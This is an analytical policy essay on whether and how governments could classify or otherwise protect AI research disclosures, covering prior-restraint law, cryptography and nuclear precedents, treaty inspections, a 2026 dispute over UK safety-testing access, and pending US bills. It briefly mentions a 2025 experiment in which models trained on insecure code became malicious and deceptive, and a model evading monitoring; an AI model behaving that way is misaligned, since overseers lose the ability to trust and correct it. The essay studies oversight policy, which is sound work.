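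AI research agents could make it easier to prove that work was done independently of a classified briefing, because the company can record everything an agent reads. The company could also keep a copy of the model from before the briefing and rerun it from the same starting point. If the copy found the same method, that would show the method could be found without the briefing, but it wouldn't prove that the original work hadn't used it.

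Under the born-secret rule, as Zhang and Henderson note, independent discovery is no defence for nuclear weapon data.

### The constitutional test for prior restraint

US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a scandal-mongering newspaper. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as blocking publication of troop ships' sailing dates in wartime.

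The 1971 Pentagon Papers case made it hard for the government to block publication on national security grounds. The Supreme Court voted six to three to let newspapers continue publishing the classified history. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication had to threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but later courts and scholars have often treated those words as the test.

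Mark and Scher conclude that a law classifying AI research would lead to prior restraints that courts would presume unconstitutional. The government could overcome that presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment clearly protects academic research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

The government would have serious difficulty showing that the harm was "immediate", because a foreign developer would have to read the published method, adapt it, train a model and then use the model to cause harm. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power the way the government had demonstrated that of nuclear weapons. A court would also consider later evidence, but the government would still have to connect the harm to a particular publication.

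Congress might have more success with a licensing system. Mark and Scher explain that courts can accept advance approval if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows an appeal to a judge, and makes the government justify a refusal. They apply this to the release of AI models. A review system for research papers could include the same protections, although courts would still closely scrutinize a rule aimed at a paper's content.

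The test also doesn't guarantee that an author will escape punishment. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White suggested that prosecutors might still bring charges after publication.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known exception began with a freelance writer, Howard Morland, who wanted to show that nuclear secrecy was preventing public debate. He had no clearance and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. Over about six months he toured weapons facilities with permission, interviewed government employees and read public sources. He then wrote an article for The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

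A political scientist who had seen a draft of the article sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors later sent the department a final version for comment, and officials asked them to remove material that the department considered Restricted Data. When the editors refused, the government went to court in March 1979. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting order on 28 March. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances so that they could read the secret evidence. Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. The lawyers therefore couldn't tell them everything about the case.

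In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that the government faced a heavy presumption against it and that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he thought Morland's article might let a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on nuclear weapons, said in a sworn statement that the public literature didn't contain the design the article described.

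Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Unlike the Pentagon Papers, the article concerned a current weapon, and Congress had passed a law that specifically covered such information.

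The government's case weakened over the next few months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift his order. Some government scientists complained that official statements in the case had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly correct.

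On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information as a hobby. The government dropped its case because it could no longer keep the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive printed the article in its November issue.

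No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right, so other courts don't have to follow him. His reasoning about blind alleys would apply fairly well to an AI method, because a good method can save a competitor many failed experiments. But the government would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to rely on, and a more efficient way to train a model is much less obviously catastrophic than a hydrogen bomb.

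### Computer code as speech

An AI method may consist partly of code, and the government could argue that publishing code is more like supplying a machine than expressing an idea. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged a similar argument in the 1990s. He wanted to publish a paper and the source code, the version people can read, of his encryption program, Snuffle. US export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a government licence.

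A district court ruled in Bernstein's case in 1996 that source code was speech. Three years later, a divided appeals panel found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein never got a final appellate ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code can do.

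Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads as an explanation. On that view, the hypothetical disclosure's two pages of explanation have the strongest claim to protection, and the forty lines of code also have a good one. But since Bernstein's case, courts have often upheld restrictions aimed at what software does, including limits on sharing files for making untraceable guns.

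### A company that has agreed to secrecy

The prior-restraint test protects a company much less once it has signed an agreement to keep something secret or submit its papers for review. The government could sue for breach of contract, and it won against Snepp without showing that his book had revealed any secret.

It is unclear how far the Snepp ruling would extend to a company's own research. Snepp was a government employee who got his information through a position of trust, whereas an AI company that volunteers its own method did not learn it from the government. In 1972 a federal appeals court enforced a secrecy agreement against Victor Marchetti, another former CIA officer, but only for classified information that the government hadn't officially disclosed. A company could use that ruling to argue that the government may review its papers for official secrets but may not suppress the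 company's own unclassified ideas.

The company's consent would also be questionable if a law threatened it with large daily fines for refusing to cooperate. Courts sometimes stop the government from requiring people to give up constitutional rights in return for a benefit, but they haven't settled how this limit applies to research disclosures.

A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating the agreement's terms before signing. The agreement could limit review to information that officials supplied, include a sealed list of the company's earlier work, and treat a paper as approved if the government missed a deadline. Staff who signed SF 312 would still be personally bound by it.

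### What happened in cryptography

Cryptography is the closest precedent for private researchers working in a field that an intelligence agency wanted to keep to itself. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

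Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a less confrontational arrangement. The American Council on Education, a university association, set up a study group with the NSA's support. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would harm research.

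Some researchers took part in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. This may show that the scheme was reasonable, or that few papers contained anything the agency thought it could still keep secret. Academic cryptography continued to grow, and nobody has shown that the review prevented serious harm.

In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers while designing an encryption standard for the government. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it and published it around 1990, and an IBM researcher then revealed that the company had known about it since 1974. The secrecy delayed public knowledge of the technique by about 16 years, which may have protected some codes but also left other designers unaware of a weakness in their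 own ciphers.

In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle for voluntary review. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had reviewed the paper passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. An AI company that sells models to the Pentagon might also find such a request hard to refuse, and might be unable to stop reviewers from leaking the paper.

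### What AI companies would stop publishing

Frontier AI companies already publish few of their training methods, so the harm from classification would depend largely on whether it also affected safety research, which companies have more reason to share with competitors.

Officials would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI systems follow people's wishes, and it then became an important method for building better products. A government that had classified the technique for its commercial and strategic value would also have kept it from people trying to make models safer.

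Some safety findings could themselves look dangerous. Mark and Scher cite a 2025 experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes also made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. The result showed developers an unexpected side effect of training, but an official could also see it as instructions for producing a harmful model. If reading about the experiment required a clearance, few outside researchers could repeat it or look for a way to prevent the effect.

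Companies would probably still publish system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and risks, because these rarely need to explain a training method in full. The cards would be less detailed, though. A company couldn't publish its model's score on a classified cyber test, and might have to omit an account of how the model evaded monitoring. Readers would then find it harder to tell whether a company left out a result because it was classified or because it was embarrassing.

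Individual researchers would also lose out, because published papers help them change jobs, win academic posts and show that a discovery was theirs. Foreign researchers can also use their publications to support applications for US extraordinary-ability visas. Nuclear weapons scientists can earn recognition through classified conferences and reports, but these would do little for an AI researcher whose next employer has no clearance. Because the SF 312 nondisclosure agreement lasts for life, researchers who moved to a university would still have to worry about disclosing classified information they had read.

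A narrow rule could avoid some of these problems. In the hypothetical disclosure, the government could protect the forty lines of code and the explanation of how they work, while the company published the finding that AI agents had devised a major improvement without a human suggesting it. Other developers and the public could learn much about AI research automation from that finding, although it would also give competitors a hint.

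## Foreign governments and international inspectors

Suppose the United States and China agree to ban certain AI research, and a Chinese inspector asks to see the training method in the hypothetical disclosure. If US officials have classified the method, the inspector can't read it, because non-citizens can't hold US clearances and officials would have classified the method largely to keep it from China. Officials would also be most likely to classify the powerful methods, which an inspector most needs to see.

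American reviewers could instead read the method and report that it complied with the ban, but China would have to trust their report. Inspectors of chemical plants and nuclear sites have faced similar problems for decades. Allies can also have disputes over access even when nothing is classified, as Britain found in September 2026.

### Sharing US secrets with other governments

Foreign officials can sometimes read US classified information without a US clearance. Their own government vets them, and the United States relies on that vetting under a security agreement. It has such agreements with dozens of countries.

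The US National Disclosure Policy sets five conditions for disclosing classified military information. A disclosure must fit US foreign policy and must not harm US military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does. The United States must gain at least as much as it gives away, and officials may release only what the purpose requires.

American officials could probably release a training method to Britain under these conditions, but not to China. A treaty with China might satisfy the condition about gains, because checking a rival's research is valuable, but officials still wouldn't trust Beijing to keep the method from Chinese AI companies.

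A company can't decide for itself who may receive classified information, so Google DeepMind would need the US government's permission to discuss a classified method with its own London staff.

Under Executive Order 13526, US officials can also classify information that another government gives them in confidence, and the order presumes that a leak of that information would damage national security. US officials could therefore classify a British government assessment of an American company's research even if the research was not classified.

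Restricted Data has stricter rules. The United States can share it only under an agreement for cooperation, such as the one with Australia that covered SILEX. Congress can block such an agreement before it takes effect. Information on weapon design can go only to a country that has already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons. Britain has received such information under a 1958 agreement.

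An amendment from the 1990s allows the president to share Restricted Data to help verify a treaty, but only under an agreement for cooperation. The United States and Russia tried to negotiate one so they could check the dismantling of each other's warheads, but the talks stalled in 1995. If Congress wrote a similar law for AI research, it could include the same exception, but the exception would be of little use unless another government was willing to sign an agreement.

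### The dispute over the UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra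 before its release.

The White House's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint's summary of the report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it followed this policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

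| Model | Did the UK institute test it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before release |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not before release; no public confirmation since |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Unconfirmed |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, a minister confirmed in October that tests were under way |

On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, the companies launched the three models listed in the third row. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* treats these models as covered by the request, but neither company had confirmed this when the article was published.

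Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had earlier said, when it launched Mythos 5.1, that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible, which suggests that the decision about their access wasn't entirely its own.

The British government avoided a public argument. An official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while others played down its likely effect, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came at an awkward time because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI.

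The White House soon reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named only Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes his warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

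Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, counting from the launch.

Nobody is known to have classified any of these models. The White House made a request about access, and private American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 throughout. The companies may have been free to refuse, but Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. June's export controls had barred all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from two of its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). DW reports that the controls applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. They lasted about three weeks.

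Because the September request was informal, the White House could withdraw it easily, and Britain had no published criteria to meet, no deadline and no formal way to appeal. If officials had classified a model, Britain could at least have asked for its release under the disclosure rules, but the company could no longer have shared it voluntarily.

### How Britain vets the institute's staff

The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its job adverts, the institute has required new staff to pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and criminal convictions. It has also strongly preferred candidates who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, and has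 asked for higher clearances only for particular posts.

Two higher levels of British vetting are closer to American clearances. The Security Check, which includes a review of finances, is usually required for regular access to Secret material. Developed Vetting, for Top Secret material, adds a long personal interview. Most unclassified company material would probably fall under Official, the lowest British classification, so staff could handle it without either level of vetting.

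British vetting depends less on citizenship than American vetting does. Some posts are only for British citizens, but the Security Check normally requires about five years of UK residence, so that investigators have a record to examine. The institute's adverts have encouraged people of any nationality to apply. A Canadian researcher living in London could therefore test an American company's unreleased model, but couldn't get a US clearance to discuss the results at a classified meeting in Washington.

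This flexibility helps the institute hire experts, but a company worried about espionage might want stricter checks for anyone reading its methods. In September, American officials cited the security of their own systems as the reason, not the vetting of British staff.

### Chemical inspections and managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial chemical plants whose owners have trade secrets. The inspectors don't need a security clearance from the country they visit, but that country can reject individual inspectors in advance. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the organisation sorts confidential information into three levels and limits access to people who need to know it.

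A member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The host may then use managed access, showing inspectors enough to check compliance while hiding unrelated secrets. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether substances listed in the convention are present. It can also let inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

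Inspectors of AI companies could read a random sample of the 300 run logs in the hypothetical disclosure. Suppose three of the logs record forbidden experiments. Inspectors who read 30 logs have about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. If they read 150, the chance rises to about 88%, but they also see half of the company's failed ideas. Sampling can't detect forbidden experiments that the company has left out of the logs.

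Managed access has been little tested in the most hostile cases. Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, which hosts have no right to refuse. The American law implementing the convention nevertheless lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress attached the same condition to inspections of frontier AI companies, a rival country could hardly rely on a right to inspect them.

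Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, isn't liable if its staff leak a secret. American law partly makes up for this by letting companies sue the US government for harm caused by inspectors' wrongful acts. An AI company would probably want similar protection, although it would struggle to prove how much money it lost when a method leaked.

The OPCW has had security problems. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to hack its network from a nearby car park. In 2020 an internal inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over the investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Both disagreed with the investigation's conclusions, and their supporters saw them as whistleblowers. The case shows that confidentiality rules can also hide disagreements among inspectors,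 although it didn't involve a company's trade secrets.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its staff must keep industrial secrets confidential, and countries can object to particular inspectors. Many countries also accept a protocol that gives inspectors wider access but allows the host to protect commercially sensitive information.

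Brazil tested these protections in 2004 at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende. It had screened off its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, and said it was protecting its own technology. After months of negotiation, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the pipes and connections without seeing the whole machines. Inspectors could still measure how much uranium entered and left the plant, so they didn't need to know exactly how the centrifuges worked.

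Inspectors can't check AI research in quite the same way, because a data centre's electricity use reveals little about the methods behind an experiment.

Iran's disputes with the IAEA have been more serious. Iranian officials have repeatedly accused the agency of leaking information to the country's enemies, which the agency denies. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The IAEA reported in 2025 that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents. An AI inspectorate would face the same danger, since a government under inspection could learn a lot from the inspectors' notes about their suspicions.

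Iraq complained that United Nations weapons inspectors were spying on it, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The inspectorate relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by national governments, which made it hard to separate inspectors' loyalty to the UN from their loyalty to those governments. Frontier AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries, so an international AI inspectorate might have to borrow its staff in the same way.

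The United States also protects its most sensitive nuclear work by keeping inspectors out altogether. It voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect civilian facilities but excludes those with direct significance for national security. An AI treaty with the same exclusion would be easy to evade. A government could move its best researchers into a classified project and invite inspectors to examine everything else.

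### Two designs for an AI agreement

Governments could each use their own cleared reviewers and exchange only the conclusions, or create an international body with its own confidentiality rules. Belfield makes a related distinction between an organisation that certifies countries' regulatory systems, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping, and one that monitors companies and data centres directly. He treats these as ends of a spectrum, so an agreement could combine the two.

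| | National cleared reviewers | International body |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the method | Citizens vetted by their own government | Inspectors from several countries |
| What the other country receives | A finding, such as "complies" | A finding from inspectors it helped to choose |
| What the inspected country takes on trust | That the other country's reviewers are equally strict | That inspectors won't leak what they remember and hackers won't steal their notes |
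| What the other country takes on trust | That the reviewers are honest and competent and saw everything | That managed access didn't conceal a violation |

The national design protects secrets better, but its findings are weak evidence to a rival government, because a government that is cheating may still report compliance. To use hypothetical figures, suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is secretly breaking the agreement. If the United States would report compliance 95% of the time even when cheating, a favourable report lowers China's estimate only to about 19%. If international inspectors would miss a violation half the time, their favourable report lowers it to about 11%.

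Allies might accept that limitation. Britain could read an American finding, ask follow-up questions through existing intelligence channels, and compare the finding with the institute's own tests of the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions, partly because neither AI superpower controls it. The September dispute weakens that case, because the White House interrupted the institute's access with a request.

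The international design needs inspectors who can recognise a forbidden method but won't use or pass on what they learn. The host country could reject inspectors it distrusts, although a country with something to hide might reject the most capable ones. Long bans on working for AI companies would reduce the temptation to sell a method, but would do little to stop an inspector from secretly reporting to a government. If the method is two pages long and short enough to memorise, the remaining risk might be more than either the US or Chinese government would accept.

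Inspectors could perhaps use a machine to check classified information without seeing it themselves. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to inspect plutonium from weapons without revealing its classified properties. Instruments would measure a sealed container, and an "information barrier" would let inspectors see only whether the contents met agreed criteria. Prototypes worked, but the governments never put the system into use.

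The automated code review that Scher describes would apply a similar idea to AI research. The host would have to trust that the software wasn't copying its methods, and the other country would have to trust that the host hadn't tampered with the software or given it harmless code in place of the real code. Both could inspect the software beforehand and try it on invented research projects. Testing it would be harder than testing a plutonium detector, because the detector checked a few physical measurements, while the software would have to recognise a forbidden idea that nobody had written down before.

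## Protected channels that do not use classification

US law already protects secrets that companies give to federal agencies, even if they aren't classified. Drug companies, for example, send unpublished manufacturing methods to the Food and Drug Administration and keep using them. The restrictions mostly bind the government, so a company can still publish its own material or show it to foreign staff, subject to export controls. The protection is weakest against hackers and people who read the material and later change jobs.

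### What the law already forbids

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job, though prosecutions are very rare. The Act applies to federal officers and employees, so it generally doesn't bind contractors or state officials, and it probably doesn't bind former federal officials. Companies can't sue under it, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1979, in a case brought by Chrysler, that they can challenge a planned disclosure under general administrative law.

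The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure. Until 2019, companies often had to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in a case about a South Dakota newspaper that wanted food-stamp sales figures. Information now qualifies if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A training method kept on guarded servers should qualify easily. Agencies normally have to warn a company and consider its objections before releasing its material.

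Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act allows an agency to refuse a request for a company's confidential commercial information, but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually does require the agency to refuse. Neither law reliably keeps the material from Congress, whose members may want to discuss it publicly.

The rules on controlled unclassified information require officials to mark the documents they cover, store them securely and share them only for a lawful government purpose. Contractors who receive the documents accept similar duties by agreement. The rules don't apply to information that a company keeps on its own systems and didn't get from the government, so they don't cover the company's original. They also create no criminal penalty of their own.

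These protections do not stop hackers. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce. Several bills in Congress would have AI companies send their reports to the Commerce Department.

The law also gives the company limited protection if an official reads the two-page method in the hypothetical disclosure, resigns and joins a rival. Federal rules on former officials mainly restrict lobbying and don't generally forbid working for a competitor. The company could sue for theft of its trade secret, and prosecutors could seek up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. But either would have to prove that the rival got the method from the official's memory and not from its own research.

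Lawsuits can expose a disclosure too. An author suing an AI company over copyright could demand the documents it gave the government, because courts do not give trade secrets absolute protection. A judge would probably limit access to the lawyers and their experts, but more people would still see the documents.

### Nuclear plants, chemical plants and infrastructure

Three older regimes go further by restricting who may read certain unclassified information:

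| Regime | Who may read it | Is the firm free to use and publish its own data? | Penalty for leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information (security at nuclear plants) | People who need to know it and have passed a background check with fingerprints | It can use the data but not publish it | Fines, or up to two years in prison for wilful violations |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Trained people who need to know it | Not its security plans; ordinary business records are generally unaffected | Civil penalties, or discipline for federal staff |
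| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Trained people who need to know it | Yes | Up to a year in prison and dismissal for federal officials |

Safeguards Information comes closest to classification. Congress created the category in 1980 for details such as guard schedules and alarm layouts, which could help someone sabotage a reactor or steal nuclear material. The plant's background check covers criminal records, past jobs, education and references, but the rules don't limit access to US citizens. Staff must process the information on computers that unauthorised people can't reach through a network. A similar arrangement would suit the 300 run logs in the hypothetical disclosure. But the restrictions apply to the plant as well as the government, so copying them word for word for AI would stop a company from publishing its own method.

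The chemical regime protected the security plans and vulnerability assessments that high-risk plants prepared for the government. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, but the government still had the files. Six months later, hackers broke into the system that held them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned that they might have accessed plants' security plans and the personal details of people screened for terrorist links. A law on AI disclosures could reduce this risk by requiring agencies to delete submissions when a programme ends.

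The infrastructure regime is the most generous to companies. They submit information voluntarily, and the government can't release it under freedom-of-information laws or use it directly against them in a civil lawsuit. These restrictions bind only recipients, so a submitter's own copy keeps its ordinary legal status. A California court confirmed this in 2009, when it rejected Santa Clara County's argument that submitting its digital map to the Department of Homeland Security excused it from giving the map to a campaign group.

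An AI company would want that rule, but the regime covers only information about the security of critical infrastructure. A report of an AI system attacking a power company might qualify, but a description of a cheaper way to train a chatbot almost certainly wouldn't.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. It defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only officials with "a specific need to know" could read the summaries, but the bill doesn't require them to have clearances or pass any other check.

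Outside auditors would see much more. They could demand access to any records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, though the company could require them to read the records on its premises without taking notes or copies. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the department at least every six months. The company could impose security rules on that organisation only if they were "narrowly tailored", and officials could ask for the material supporting its reports. The government could obtain the run logs this way, even though the quarterly summary wouldn't include them.

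The bill specifically exempts the verification reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not the quarterly summaries, which would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the summaries, and the federal Trade Secrets Act wouldn't bind their staff. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for officials who leak.

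The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require something closer to a true research disclosure. Developers would have seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", could materially accelerate or automate AI research, if they reasonably believed this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. The hypothetical disclosure might well qualify, because no human suggested the method. But a company could argue that its agents were prompted, because someone had told them to look for improvements.

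This bill would exempt reports from federal and state disclosure laws and preserve the company's trade-secret rights. It would also bar governments from using a report to regulate or bring an enforcement action against the company that sent it. These protections should ease companies' fear of government action, which clearances can't do. But officials could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and a worried official could interpret that exception broadly.

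The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would have to follow the same restrictions. The department would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent and otherwise within 30 days. The bill doesn't specify how much detail they would get. Like the FRONTIER Act, it has no specific penalty for officials who leak.

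Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which had a single sponsor, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's main author, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

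Then the Democrats won both chambers, and the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but not the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so it's too early to know whether the confidentiality gaps will remain.

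In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits and data-sharing under the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner 2026, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). This objection has some force when copies go to dozens of offices, but less when an auditor reads the material in the company's own building.

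### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the FRONTIER Act draws heavily on it. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass reports to other parts of the state government or to federal agencies after considering the risk to trade secrets.

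New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other business information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

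These channels might not last, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from enforcing their own new requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline would let stronger state laws survive, so a company could owe similar reports to the federal government, California and New York. This would better protect the public if one government stopped reading the reports, but hackers could steal them from any of the three.

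The EU AI Act has a more complete confidentiality rule. Article 78, which has applied since August 2025, requires regulators and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement.

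EU staff also have a treaty duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. This covers former officials more clearly than the American Trade Secrets Act does, although it would be just as hard to prove that someone had used a remembered idea. Article 78 doesn't restrict what the company does with its own information, so the company could publish a method in California while EU staff in Brussels were still keeping it confidential.

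### Evaluators inside the company

A company can also let outsiders read its research without sending it anywhere. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These public promises were not legal duties, so an evaluator's right to read, copy or publish anything would depend on a contract with the company.

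In the invented case, embedded evaluators could read the method and all 300 logs on the company's computers, question the researchers, and give officials a short finding. The government would never hold the method, so hackers couldn't steal it from an agency. The evaluators would also build up knowledge of the company that an official on a one-day visit wouldn't have.

The contract would need to settle how much control the company has over the finding and the evaluators. Officials may not trust a finding the company can edit, and evaluators may soften their conclusions if the company can dismiss them for annoying it. Evaluators might also leave for a rival. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally voids agreements that stop people working for competitors, so the company would have to rely on confidentiality terms and trade-secret law.

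Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that outside testing organisations can replace official reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and information about their training. He has a good point about tests that depend on classified intelligence, but an evaluator doesn't need a clearance to check whether AI agents designed an experiment. Capacity is also a problem for the government. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times what it has.

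### One disclosure by three routes

Suppose the company in the hypothetical disclosure uses an unclassified channel with vetted readers. Four officials pass background checks and agree not to work for an AI company for two years. They read the method on paper at the company's office and search the logs on an isolated computer there. They leave with the compute split, which their agency handles as controlled unclassified information, and a one-page finding that agents devised the method and the saving is real. The following week the company publishes the method and moves two of its inventors, one Canadian and one Chinese, to a new project.

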